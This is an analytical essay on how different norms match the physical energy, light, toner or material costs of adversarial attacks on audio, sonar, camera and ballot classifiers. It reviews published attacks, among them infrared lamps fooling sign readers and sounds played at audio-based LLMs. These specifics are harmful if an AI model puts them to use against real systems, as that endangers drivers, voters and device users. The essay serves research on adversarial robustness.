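A loudspeaker's efficiency depends on frequency. A small cone moves too little air to radiate low notes well, so it converts less of its electrical power into sound at 100 Hz than at 1,000 Hz. The room then changes the sound, because walls reflect it and curtains and carpets absorb high notes more than low ones.

Write $\hat\delta_k$ for the part of the received perturbation at frequency k, $\eta_k$ for the share of electricity that the loudspeaker turns into sound there, and $H_k$ for the gain from loudspeaker to microphone. The attacker has to emit $\hat\delta_k/H_k$, so the electrical energy is proportional to

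$$\sum_k w_k\,|\hat\delta_k|^2, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{\eta_k |H_k|^2}.$$

If all the weights were equal, this would reduce to the ordinary squared l2 norm by Parseval's theorem. Otherwise it is the square of a frequency-weighted l2 norm. As with unequal gains in radio, two perturbations of equal l2 norm can differ in cost by a factor of up to the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest.

Suppose a loudspeaker has an efficiency of 0.05% at 100 Hz and 1% at 1,000 Hz, and the room reduces the energy of the 1,000 Hz tone to a quarter but does not affect the 100 Hz tone. The weights are 1/0.0005 = 2,000 at 100 Hz and 1/(0.01 × 0.25) = 400 at 1,000 Hz.

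| Received energy at 100 Hz | Received energy at 1,000 Hz | l2 norm | Electrical energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,200 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 400 |

Without the room, the low tone would take 20 times as much energy as the high one, instead of five times as much. A room can also widen the gap, because reflections may nearly cancel a tone at one spot and reinforce it half a metre away. The weights therefore apply only to one position of the loudspeaker and one of the microphone.

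The order of the signs also matters, although none of the four measures depends on it. If all 256 samples of the spread perturbation are positive, it is a 16-millisecond push of air with most of its energy below about 60 Hz, which a small loudspeaker can barely reproduce. If the signs alternate, it is a tone at 8,000 Hz. The concentrated perturbation is a click with equal energy at all frequencies, so its physical cost depends on the average of the weights.

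An attack may fail if its design ignores how the speaker, room and microphone change the sound. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played altered speech from a portable speaker to a laptop ten times for each version of the attack. The full design process simulated more than 700 rooms and represented the speaker and microphone with a filter that passes 50 to 8,000 Hz. With this version, the recogniser returned exactly the attacker's words in 40% of trials. Leaving out the filter reduced this to 20%, though the difference could be chance with so few trials. Leaving out the simulated rooms reduced it to zero and raised the share of wrong speech sounds from 3% to 91%.

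Protopopov also uses a kind of weighted l2 norm, but to conceal the perturbation. Loud speech hides weaker sounds of similar frequency, and the norm measures how far the perturbation rises above the level that the speech can hide. Its weights are based on human hearing instead of the loudspeaker's use of electricity. A low hum may go unheard despite using much more electricity than a 3,000 Hz whistle that stands out.

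The energy needed rises with distance at all frequencies. In open air, sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so keeping the same level at 50 centimetres as at 10 takes 25 times the energy. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes a privacy tool that alters speech so that machines misrecognise it. Its recordings, played from a laptop, defeated Google Assistant in ten of ten cases at 10 centimetres and five of ten at 50.

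### A drone that navigates by its own noise

Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025), in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, limit both the peak and the energy of an attacking sound. Their simulated drone uses a ring of microphones to pick up its own rotor noise and the echoes, and works out its position in a room from them. The attacker's stationary loudspeaker plays a sum of sine waves, with one set of amplitudes that has to work wherever the drone flies.

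The search for these amplitudes raises the drone's position error while penalising any sound s that exceeds either of two limits:

$$\max\{0,\ \|s\|_\infty-\beta\} \;+\; \max\Big\{0,\ \sum_t s(t)^2-\gamma\Big\}.$$

Here β limits the largest sample and γ limits the sum of the squared samples. The paper adds this penalty to the error it maximises, which would reward exceeding the limits, so the sign is presumably a mistake. Shor and colleagues call the sum of squares power. Strictly, it is proportional to energy, but for a repeating sound the energy per cycle is proportional to average power. Because the limits are enforced only by penalties, the finished sound may exceed β or γ if that increases the error enough.

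The two limits exclude different sounds. A limit of 2.56 on the summed squares admits both standard perturbations, and adding a limit of 0.1 on the peak excludes the concentrated one. With only a peak limit, the permitted energy would grow with the length of the recording.

Shor and colleagues justify both limits as ways to conceal the sound. They limit amplitude because a sound that drowned out the rotors would be easy to separate from them. They limit power because it tracks how loud the sound seems to people, and because the limit discourages irregular bursts that a detector could notice. Both quantities are also relevant to physical cost, as energy and peak power are for a radio transmitter.

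Both limits apply to the sound at the source. The level at the microphones changes as the drone moves, so an attacker could not reliably stay within a limit set there. The physical cost also arises at the source, which is another reason to set the limits there.

The attack uses only frequencies between 50 Hz and 2 kHz, a range meant to reflect what a loudspeaker can produce. Each sine wave must also repeat a whole number of times per rotor cycle, since a sound with a different rhythm would be easy to detect. As a norm, the frequency limit weights all frequencies in the range equally and gives the rest infinite weight. The efficiency of a real loudspeaker falls off gradually, and many small ones would have trouble producing even low frequencies well above 50 Hz.

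Without an attack, the average position error was 4.87%, on a scale where coordinates run from 0 to 1. At the highest limits, β = 1 and γ = 2, it was 37.4%. Shor and colleagues chose these maximums to stay within half the average amplitude and power of the rotors' sound. They also tested three pairs of limits with added background noise:

| β | γ | Error, weak noise | Error, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
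| No attack | No attack | 4.9% | 14.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 34.5% | 34.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 37.2% | 35.0% |

Extra energy soon adds little to the error. Going from the third row to the fourth quadruples the limit on summed squares but adds less than three percentage points of error. In the tests without noise, the error hardly changed once β reached 0.5 and γ reached 1. Searching for the best loudspeaker position made almost no difference compared with leaving the loudspeaker in the centre of the room, though the search never moved it far.

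The drone can also counter the attack by shifting the timing of its rotors and comparing the recordings, which lets it work out most of the attacker's sound and subtract it. This reduced the error from 37% to below 6%, even though the attacker's loudspeaker emitted the same energy.

### Distances on a decibel image

Many sound classifiers do not take in pressure samples. They take in a spectrogram, an image showing how much power each frequency has in each short stretch of time. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, simulated a submarine that emits a steady tone in a 100-metre square of seawater. A second device, the interferer, emits a sound f(t) from about 8 metres away, and a detector some 70 metres from the interferer listens to both. The pressure u follows the wave equation,

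$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial t^2} = c^2\nabla^2 u + q,$$

where c is 1,525 metres per second and q represents the two sources. The equation is linear, so doubling f doubles the interferer's share of the pressure at the detector. Up to this point, a weighted sum of squares still connects the received perturbation to the emitted energy.

The connection breaks when the detector converts the received signal s into decibels, with $\hat s = 10\log_{10}|\mathcal{F}s|^2$, where $\mathcal{F}$ splits the signal into frequencies in short time windows. Suppose one pixel of the spectrogram already has amplitude a, and the interferer contributes d. The pixel's value changes by

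$$20\log_{10}\left|1+\frac{d}{a}\right| \text{ decibels.}$$

Raising a pixel by 6 decibels means adding a contribution about equal to what is already there. This takes 1 unit of received energy for a loud pixel with a = 1, and 0.0001 units for a quiet pixel with a = 0.01. The two changes have the same size under any norm of the image, but their energies differ by a factor of 10,000.

If d = −2a, the interferer delivers an energy of 4a² but the pixel does not change, because the received wave is inverted and keeps its strength. For small contributions in phase with the existing sound, the pixel changes by about 8.7 d/a decibels. The squared l2 norm of the image therefore weights each contribution by 1/a², which depends on the sound already present and not on the attacker's loudspeaker.

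Bassett and colleagues point out that weaker interfering signals take less energy to emit and are harder to detect, but they set no limit on the source's amplitude or power. They restrict only its frequencies, to between 100 and 6,000 Hz, so that a real speaker could produce the sound. With 6,000 time steps per simulated second, nothing above 3,000 Hz can occur, so only the lower limit has any effect. To keep the signals small, they started each search from silence, checked every ten search steps whether the classifier had made a mistake, and stopped at the first success or after 100 steps. Stopping early tends to produce weak signals, but it does not limit their strength or find the weakest one that works.

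The attacks reduced the accuracy of three classifiers from 96–98% to almost zero. The interferer's amplitude was about a tenth of the submarine's in one example and about a twentieth in another. If the waveforms had similar shapes, the interferer's power would be about 1% and 0.25% of the submarine's. Bassett and colleagues describe many of the other signals as much smaller in amplitude than the submarine's, but don't give their energies.

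### Decibels in a file and decibels in a room

Decibels can also describe the perturbation itself, and researchers have used them for quite different quantities. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that an early speech recogniser, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, transcribed any phrase they chose. Following the custom for images, they compared the largest samples:

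$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\|x\|_\infty}.$$

The perturbation's largest sample averaged −31 dB relative to the speech's largest, or about 2.8% of its size. The search minimised the squared l2 norm only because minimising the peak directly tended to oscillate without settling.

Under this measure, the concentrated perturbation is 24 dB louder than the spread one, although they have equal energy. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) instead uses the ratio of l2 norms, $\mathrm{SNR} = 20\log_{10}(\|x\|_2/\|\delta\|_2)$, which is the PSR with its sign reversed. Converting between the two requires the PAPR of both signals:

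$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = -\mathrm{SNR} + \mathrm{PAPR}_\delta - \mathrm{PAPR}_x .$$

If the perturbation had a PAPR of 10 dB and the speech had a PAPR of 15 dB, a peak measure of −31 dB would correspond to an SNR of 26 dB.

Both ratios compare numbers in a file, and the volume control sets how many pascals those numbers become. This hardly mattered for Carlini and Wagner, whose altered recordings stopped working when played through the air. It matters more in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, where Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) also played their sounds aloud. They limited the peak to 0.01 or 0.1 of the largest value the file can hold, and the length to two or four seconds. Every combination succeeded every time when fed in as a file, although the loosest limits allow 200 times the energy of the tightest at the same volume setting. Turning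 up the volume by 20 dB would make the quieter sound as strong as the louder one. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test in which played-back attacks raised a recogniser's word error rate from 7% to 78% at a fixed volume, which it does not state.

A sound level meter gives an absolute reading, $20\log_{10}(p_{\mathrm{rms}}/p_0)$, where $p_{\mathrm{rms}}$ is the root-mean-square pressure and $p_0$ is 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest audible sound. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), a study of attacks on voice-driven language models, reports such levels for the surroundings: 36 to 38 dB in the quiet room and 50 or 60 dB of competing sound at the receiver, with the attacker's source one to four metres away. Radiated power can be calculated from a level and a distance. In open air, a source must radiate about 13 microwatts to produce 60 dB at one metre, and 0.2 milliwatts to produce it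 at four metres. To calculate the power from a figure of −31 dB relative to the speech, one would also need to know the speech level and the waveforms.

The perturbation may account for only a small part of the energy an attacker uses, even when it is measured, because attackers often play a whole recording. *TransferBreaker* (2026) keeps the perturbation 27 dB below the speech, at about 1/500 of the speech's energy. If an attacker played such a recording aloud, nearly all the electricity would go to the speech, and the perturbation could change the total by at most about 9%, even if perfectly aligned with the speech.

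Some attackers drop the limit on the perturbation. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attack hidden in generated music, with no restriction on amplitude. The limit was there to conceal the attack, but the music already passes as ordinary background sound, so the perturbation can use more energy.

In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) generate new recordings, such as a different gunshot or a different kitten's meow, that classifiers mistake for something else. They argue that distance from one particular waveform is the wrong limit for an attacker who can create the whole sound. That distance also doesn't measure the energy needed to play a sound. Two unrelated recordings with an l2 norm of 1 are typically about 1.4 apart, but they take the same energy to play through a loudspeaker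 that is equally efficient at all frequencies.

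## Light projected onto an object or into a camera

A camera pixel measures intensity, the amount of light it collects over a set time, so doubling a change in its value takes twice the light. The light an attacker must shine on a road sign or into a lens is therefore proportional to the perturbation's l1 norm. Antennas and microphones record amplitude, so doubling a perturbation quadruples its energy, which is proportional to the squared l2 norm. The l1 result holds only while pixel values are proportional to light, which they are not in most image files, and the electrical energy the attacker uses may not be proportional to the light.

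### Adding up light

Light's amplitude is the strength of its electric field, but a pixel responds only to average power because the field reverses hundreds of trillions of times a second. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) write a pixel's reading as the exposure time multiplied by the light reaching the pixel, and an attacker's lamp adds to that light. Separate lamps have no fixed phase relation, so their powers add. *Filterless Multi-Color VLC via DC-Biased QCT* (2025), a study of communication by LED light, also adds the mean powers of several LEDs.

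If a reading of 1 takes q joules of light at the pixel, and every change is positive, the perturbation's energy is

$$E = q\sum_i \delta_i = q\,\|\delta\|_1 .$$

The spread perturbation takes 25.6q and the concentrated one takes 1.6q, so the spread one needs 16 times as much light at the same l2 norm. A pixel that saturates at 1 could not record a change of 1.6, but halving both perturbations, to 0.05 and 0.8 per affected pixel, leaves the ratio at 16.

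The constant q also accounts for resolution. Splitting every pixel into four quadruples the l1 norm of a uniform change, but each smaller pixel needs only a quarter of the light to give the same reading.

Communication engineers have long budgeted light this way. Lapidoth, Moser and Wigger (2009), in *On the Capacity of Free-Space Optical Intensity Channels*, studied short infrared links of the kind that once connected handheld devices. Their input X is proportional to light intensity, so it cannot be negative, and they place two limits on it:

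$$\mathbb{E}[X] \le \mathcal{E}, \qquad X \le A .$$

Limiting the average saves the battery, and limiting the peak protects people's eyes. Both are limits on the input itself "and not on its square as usual in radio communication". For a list of N values, the mean is the l1 norm divided by N and the peak is the l-infinity norm, so an optical transmitter is limited in both norms. If the 256 samples are successive moments of one lamp's output, the concentrated perturbation uses a sixteenth as much energy as the spread one but needs a lamp 16 times as bright. A radio transmitter would need 256 times the peak power.

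Some of the squared l2 norm comes back in the wiring. *On Error Rate Approximations for FSO Systems with Weak Turbulence* (2025) keeps two kinds of power apart, computing optical power from the signal's mean and electrical power from its mean square. An LED falls between them. With a suitable constant current added, its light is proportional to the current through it, as in the transmitter that *Optical Wireless Ether* (2025) describes. The voltage across an LED hardly changes, so most of the electricity it draws is proportional to the current as well, but resistance adds a loss that grows with the current's square:

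$$P = V_0 I + R I^2 .$$

Suppose the LED needs 3 volts, the resistance is 0.5 ohms, and the samples are currents in amperes at 256 successive moments. The spread perturbation uses 256 × (0.3 + 0.005) = 78 units of electrical energy, and the concentrated one uses 4.8 + 1.28 = 6.1. The ratio is about 13, still much closer to the l1 norm's ratio of 16 than to the l2 norm's.

### Stored pixel values are not amounts of light

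Most cameras do not save the pixel's reading as it stands. They apply gamma encoding, which raises the reading to a power of about 1/2.2 and so leaves more of the available levels for dark tones. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, a study of attacks by projector, include this step in their model of the camera:

$$v = \mathrm{clamp}\big((L_{\mathrm{out}} + L_{\mathrm{amb}})^{1/\gamma},\,0,\,1\big),$$

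where $L_{\mathrm{out}}$ is projected light reflected by the object, $L_{\mathrm{amb}}$ is ambient light, and v is the value that the classifier receives. The clamp cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1.

The same change in v takes different amounts of light in different parts of the picture. With γ = 2.2, raising a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 takes 0.023 units of light, while raising a bright one from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 0.181, about eight times as much. For small positive changes, the total light added is $\sum_i \gamma v_i^{\gamma-1}\delta_i$, a weighted l1 norm whose weights depend on the picture.

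For large changes, the background can alter the ranking. The halved standard perturbations need these amounts of light:

| | Linear readings | Encoded, black background | Encoded, background at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (256 pixels, +0.05) | 12.8 | 0.35 | 4.7 |
| Concentrated (1 pixel, +0.8) | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Ratio | 16 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

On a black background, the light needed is $\sum_i \delta_i^{2.2}$, which is nearly the squared l2 norm. The l2 norm of an encoded picture is therefore a fair guide to light energy if the attacker is lighting a dark scene. The match is rough because practical encoding curves don't follow a pure power law near black. With sRGB, the usual standard for image files, the ratio in the middle column would be 1.7.

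### Darkening by adding light

A projector can only add light, but perturbations designed for image files usually lower about as many pixel values as they raise. An attacker can produce both changes by lighting the whole scene evenly and then dimming the projection in places. Optical links use the same method. The transmitter in *Modeling and Modulation Optimization for OWC Limited by Electronic and Photonic Bandwidth* (2026) adds a constant to a signal that has both positive and negative values, so that the result never falls below zero.

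The even lighting has to be at least as strong as the deepest cut, $d = \max_i(-\delta_i)$. In linear readings, the total light is then proportional to

$$N d + \sum_i \delta_i .$$

Brightening one pixel out of 256 by 1.6 takes 1.6 units of light. Darkening the same pixel by 1.6 takes 255 × 1.6 = 408 units, because the attacker must brighten the other 255 pixels instead. The spread perturbation takes 25.6 units if half its changes are negative. The l1 norm is only 1.6 for the darkened pixel and 25.6 for this spread perturbation, although darkening the pixel takes about 16 times as much light.

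Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, used this kind of base illumination in an early projector attack. For a metal stop sign outdoors, they set it to 140 on the projector's scale of 0 to 255 and varied the pattern around that level until a classifier classified the sign as a speed limit of 30. They treated the sign under the uniform light as the unperturbed image, reasoning that most classifiers tolerate such an offset. The norm of their perturbation therefore excludes the base light, which can easily be most of the projector's light.

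### What the surface does to the pattern

Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe the path from projector to camera with one equation. If f is the pattern sent to the projector, the camera records

$$g = V\,\mathcal{M}(f) + b .$$

The function $\mathcal{M}$ is the projector's response curve, which converts input values to brightness. Each pixel has a 3-by-3 matrix V that describes how strongly the surface reflects red, green and blue light and how much each projected colour leaks into the camera's other two colour channels. The vector b is the background light.

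They place separate limits on the two ends of this path. If $f_0$ is the base illumination, $g_0$ the picture taken under it, and δ the change to the projector's input, the limits are

$$\|g - g_0\| < \alpha, \qquad 0 \le f_0 + \delta \le 1 .$$

The first condition keeps the camera's picture close to the unperturbed one, which limits how noticeable the perturbation is. The second keeps the input within the projector's range. With the base at 140 out of 255, the input can rise by 0.45 or fall by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit depends on the equipment, and a brighter projector would relax it. Neither condition measures the total light projected.

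The surface acts as a channel whose gain, $V_i$, varies from pixel to pixel. With one colour and a linear projector, raising the camera's reading at pixel $i$ by $\eta_i$ takes $\eta_i/V_i$ of light, so the total light needed is a weighted l1 norm, $\sum_i \eta_i/V_i$. If a pale patch returns 80% of the light towards the camera and a dark patch returns 5%, the same change takes 16 times as much light on the dark patch. If the amplitude gain of a radio channel varied by the same factor, the same change would take 256 times as much energy where the gain was lower, because energy is proportional to the square of amplitude.

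The surface also determines whether an attack is possible. As f runs through every value the projector can display, the camera's possible readings at a pixel fill a small slanted box. The box is large for rough fabric but narrow for a shiny apple or a bright red shirt whose red reading is already near its maximum. If no reading inside the boxes changes the label, relaxing α does not help. For an image file, the smallest workable change depends only on the classifier's decision boundary. Here the optics set a second minimum, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that they cannot make the attack unnoticeable.

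The results varied much more with the object than with the norm. Of 64 attempts to make a classifier give an object a chosen wrong label, 31 succeeded: all 16 on a cardigan, 8 on a ball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. The attacks succeeded in 16 of 32 attempts with an l2 limit and 15 of 32 with an l-infinity limit. In a separate test on a book, correcting for the surface pixel by pixel worked for 10 of 15 target labels, while an earlier method with one colour correction for the whole scene worked for 3. The pixel-by-pixel correction requires six calibration photographs of each scene, and no norm of the pattern measures that labour.

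Simulations that misrepresent reflectance, ambient light or camera noise make attacks look easier than they are. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that an earlier attack on software that estimates distances from a single picture did worse with a real projector than in simulation, and attributes the difference to these effects.

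Han and colleagues start from a plain grey projection and measure the l2 distance between camera pictures, again to test visibility. Their pattern has to work from many viewpoints. Across five scenes and 20 new camera positions, it made three classifiers err 75% of the time, compared with 57% and 58% for two earlier methods. In further scenes, designing the pattern for 12 viewpoints instead of one raised success from 51% to 83%, while the l2 change in the picture grew by only about 17%. Most of the improvement came from preparation, which involved photographing each scene from 18 positions, about 15 minutes of training, and 30 to 45 minutes of computing.

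### When the pattern does not affect the electricity

A projector can use the same amount of electricity however much light reaches the object. An LCD projector, such as the Epson that Han and colleagues used, shines a lamp through panels that block part of the light. If the lamp runs at a constant 200 watts, it uses 2,000 joules in ten seconds, whether the picture is nearly white or nearly black. No norm of the pattern measures that energy, because the pattern does not change it.

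Some projectors dim the lamp for dark pictures, so their power consumption depends on the picture's average or maximum brightness. Power consumption comes closest to the l1 norm, with the base illumination included, in projectors that draw the picture with a laser beam of varying strength.

The cheapest attacks also work by blocking light. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that projects a pattern of squares onto traffic signs by placing a printed transparent film in front of an infrared lamp. People cannot see near-infrared light, but many car cameras can detect it. The lamp draws the same power however many squares the film blocks, but in one simulated task, going from 16 blocked squares to 192 raised the success rate by roughly 35%.

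The l0 distance of such a pattern also depends on which sign it is compared with. If the film blocks 192 of the 256 squares in a grid, the pattern differs in 64 squares from a sign that receives no infrared light, and in 192 squares from a sign that the lamp lights fully.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, used an ordinary flashlight with a coloured plastic sheet and a template with a triangular hole. Projecting a larger triangle requires a larger hole but no stronger flashlight. In simulation, the triangle cut one image-text matching model's accuracy from 93% to 11%. However, the simulated spot is 50% transparent, and ordinary blending at that level can darken a bright pixel. If the simulation blends colours this way, no flashlight, however powerful, could produce some of its perturbations.

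### Watts, distance and daylight

When an attack uses a fixed lamp, researchers can report the power it needs in watts. In their first tests, Zimmer and colleagues found that a 5-watt infrared lamp was enough in ambient light of up to 300 lux (a measure of the visible light falling on a surface), and a 12-watt lamp was enough up to 1,100 lux. Offices often have around 500 lux, and full daylight exceeds 10,000.

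Ambient light raises the power an attacker needs because the camera adapts to it. If the scene is twice as bright, automatic exposure roughly halves the exposure time, which also halves the lamp's contribution to each reading. Gamma encoding has a similar effect even when the exposure is fixed. In the camera model above, extra projected light that raises a stored value from 0.5 to 0.6 in a dark room adds only 0.056 to the stored value when ambient light contributes 0.5 units.

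If the power needed were proportional to ambient light, 5 watts at 300 lux would imply 18 watts at 1,100. The 12-watt lamp was enough, possibly because it emitted at 808 nanometres and camera sensors are usually more sensitive there than at the other lamp's 850. Scaling up from the 12-watt lamp in the same way, 10,000 lux would take about 110 watts. In Zimmer and colleagues' simulations, which assume a lamp of fixed power, the success rate for making German speed-limit signs read as the lowest limit fell as daylight increased, from 96% at 10 lux to 92% at 2,000 and 41% at 4,000.

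The power an attacker needs depends mainly on the distance between the lamp and whatever it lights. A beam with a fixed angle covers four times the area at twice the distance, so it needs four times the power for the same effect. The distance from a lit sign to the camera matters much less, because a surface does not look dimmer from further away as long as it still fills the pixel. Zimmer and colleagues placed the 12-watt lamp 2 metres from the sign and drove a camera towards it from 30 metres away at 10 and 30 kilometres an hour. Between 80% and 99% of frames gave the wrong result, depending on the task and the speed.

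Their equipment cost less than US$50, with each printed film costing about 10 cents. They put the price of infrared projectors at tens of thousands of dollars and that of infrared lasers, which earlier attackers used, at thousands. Running a 12-watt lamp for an hour costs less than half a cent at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. An attacker therefore mainly spends money on the lamp and film, and time on aligning them. The size of the perturbation matters mostly when it requires a stronger lamp.

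In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) count light sources instead of measuring their power in watts. They aimed one or two infrared lasers at a test vehicle's cameras to distort the road map that software draws from the images. Their search looks for the strongest effect with at most two lasers and uses the count only to break ties, so it keeps a second laser for any improvement, however small. The count resembles an l0 distance, but it counts devices, each of which alters many pixels. In simulation, the vehicle's planner could not reach its goal in 42% of scenes with one laser position and 53% with two, averaged over three models.

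### When more light makes a darker picture

Added light cannot darken a single exposure, but many cameras merge several exposures of different lengths to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. Domeke and colleagues shone a pulsed lamp into such cameras. The pulses reach some exposures more than others, and the merging software, which is designed for steady lighting, may then darken the whole picture.

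They simulated lamps of 2 to 20 watts at a distance of 4 metres and measured the change in the merged picture's brightness:

| Lamp power | 2 W | 4 W | 8 W | 12 W | 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | −15% | −24% | −40% | −55% | −80% |
| Day | +0.7% | +1.1% | +1.8% | +2.4% | +3.5% |

At night, ten times the power produced about five times the darkening. By day, the same lamps hardly altered the picture.

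The physical tests used a 2-watt lamp. On a Wyze security camera, steady light raised the picture's median brightness from 11 to 68, while pulsed light of matching strength at the camera lowered it to 9. The two perturbations have opposite signs and very different norms.

On an iPhone, the brightness change in the encoded picture fell from 61 units at 2 metres to 29 at 4 metres and 13 at 8 metres. The light itself should fall to a quarter and then a sixteenth of its 2-metre level, so the brightness change shrinks more slowly than the attacker's light. Turning the lamp up did not reliably increase the change, which was 39 units at a quarter of full power, 53 at half and 33 at full.

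## Ink, stickers and scratches

An attacker can also change an object once and leave the change in place, for example by printing a mark on a form, putting a sticker on a road sign or scratching a lens cover. These perturbations are passive, which means they use no power while they mislead a model. Radio signals, sounds and projected patterns need power and vanish when the attacker switches it off. The attacker pays for the materials, tools, labour and access needed for a passive perturbation at the start, and these expenses do not grow with the length of the attack.

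### Paying once

An attack that costs $c_0$ to set up and $r$ per hour to run costs $c_0 + rt$ over $t$ hours. For a passive attack, $r$ is zero, so the cost per hour, $c_0/t$, falls until somebody removes the change. The attacker usually saves little on electricity. For example, the infrared lamp that Zimmer and colleagues aimed at traffic signs costs less than half a cent an hour to run. The attacker saves more on labour, because nobody has to keep a lamp aimed and running.

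*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack passive if the attacker does nothing after installing it. This class includes posters, patches and lens stickers, but not lasers or projectors. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction by duration, separating damage to a sign, which stays until somebody repairs it, from light and shadow, which soon pass.

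Irshad and colleagues designed perturbations that look like rust, cracks and peeling paint. They trained an image generator on 4,529 photographs of damaged and undamaged signs, then searched for damage patterns that would fool a classifier. On two collections of signs, the patterns fooled eight classifiers in an average of 91% and 93% of attempts. The amount of damage depends on a factor α, which scales a change to the generator's internal code. Neither α nor a pixel norm measures how many hours of scraping or painting a pattern would take on a real sign. Somebody would have to do that work, because weather is very unlikely to produce the exact pattern that the search selected, although Irshad and colleagues describe such perturbations as emerging passively over time. For their physical test, they printed altered speed-limit signs on paper, which requires ink but no scraping.

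### Toner and vinyl

A black-and-white laser printer can only put down black toner or leave the paper bare, so it imitates grey with patterns of dots. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, printed images of 200 pixels to the inch on a printer with 1,200 dots to the inch. Each pixel therefore covered a block of 6 by 6 dots. If 0 is white paper and 1 is solid black, darkening a pixel by $\delta_i$ takes about $36\,\delta_i$ extra dots, and the extra toner is roughly

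$$M = m\sum_i \delta_i ,$$

where m is the toner in one solid black pixel. When every change darkens the paper, this is m times the l1 norm, the same rule as for light reaching a camera. When some changes lighten the print, for instance by thinning a printed outline, they save toner. A perturbation that lightens as much as it darkens uses no extra toner, whatever its norm.

Halving the two standard perturbations, as was done for light, ensures that no pixel has to be darker than solid black. The spread perturbation then takes about 461 dots and the concentrated one about 29, a ratio of 16.

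The rule is only approximate. Mahmood and colleagues found that printed and rescanned images came out darker and noisier than the originals. Gamma encoding also means that, if the printer reproduces the brightness that the encoded values represent, a small step down from white needs about twice the toner expected from its size, and the ratio rises from 16 to 28. The rest of the printing process uses the same resources for any pattern, since the printer feeds and heats the whole sheet.

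A sticker uses material by area. Vinyl costs the same whether its colour differs slightly or completely from the surface underneath, so the material depends on how many pixels change and not on how much they change. As stickers, the spread perturbation needs 256 times as much vinyl as the concentrated one. This makes the l0 distance the closest of the four measures, but only if the changed pixels form connected patches. Twenty neighbouring pixels can be one sticker, while twenty scattered pixels need twenty, with the same l0 distance. A better cost function is

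$$C = c_0 + aA + sS ,$$

where A is the area covered, S is the number of separate pieces, a and s are the prices of each, and $c_0$ is the cost of getting to the object. For a single road sign, $c_0$ is probably most of the total.

The pixel count also depends on where the camera is. A sticker seen from 40 feet covers 1/64 as many camera pixels as it does from 5 feet, although the vinyl is the same. Many sign classifiers crop the sign and rescale it to a fixed size, which removes most of this effect. The share of the sign that the sticker covers is then a usable measure of area.

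### Finding a small region with the l1 norm

The best-known sticker attack used the l1 norm to decide where to put the stickers. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wanted a classifier to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit from many distances and angles. They searched for a perturbation that minimised

$$\lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \text{average loss over many views of the sign} .$$

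The loss is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. M is a mask that equals 1 where the attacker may alter the sign and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes.

They first ran the search with p = 1 and a mask covering the whole sign. An l1 penalty tends to push many small changes to exactly zero, so the remaining changes showed which regions of the sign most affected the classifier. They then covered those regions with a smaller mask, shaped like graffiti or abstract art, and repeated the search with p = 2.

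Inside the smaller mask, a stronger change takes no more material or work, because the attacker has to cut and attach the sticker anyway. The l2 penalty still discourages strong changes there when the perturbation is computed. Eykholt and colleagues used the l1 norm to find vulnerable regions, but it also saved vinyl, because a sparse perturbation can fit on a small sticker if its pixels lie close together.

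The NPS term, or non-printability score, comes closer to a physical constraint. For each colour in the design, it multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can make, then adds up these products. A colour that the printer can match exactly contributes zero. The score therefore depends on what the attacker's equipment can do, which no norm of δ takes into account.

The experiments tested physical versions of the spread and concentrated perturbations. One attack covered a stop sign with a full-size poster that had faint changes across its face, and another added a few black and white stickers to a sign. From 15 fixed positions, both made the classifier mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign every time. From a moving car, the poster succeeded in 100% of the sampled frames and the stickers in 84.8%. A stop sign 76 centimetres wide has a face of about half a square metre, so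 the poster needs that much paper however faint its changes are. The stickers take less material, although their changes to the sign are much stronger.

### Ballots through a printer and a scanner

In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) compared printed attacks under several norms, but to test whether the attacks still work rather than to measure their physical cost. The attacks alter images of the ovals that voters fill in on a ballot. Each image is greyscale and 40 by 50 pixels, and a classifier labels the oval as blank or filled.

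They attacked four classifiers: a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters, the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-20, and CaiT, a transformer with 57 million parameters. None is used in American elections. Three of the six attacks limited the l-infinity, l2 or l1 norm. The other three limited the number of changed pixels. One of these also capped the size of each change, and another used limits that depend on how much the surrounding picture varies.

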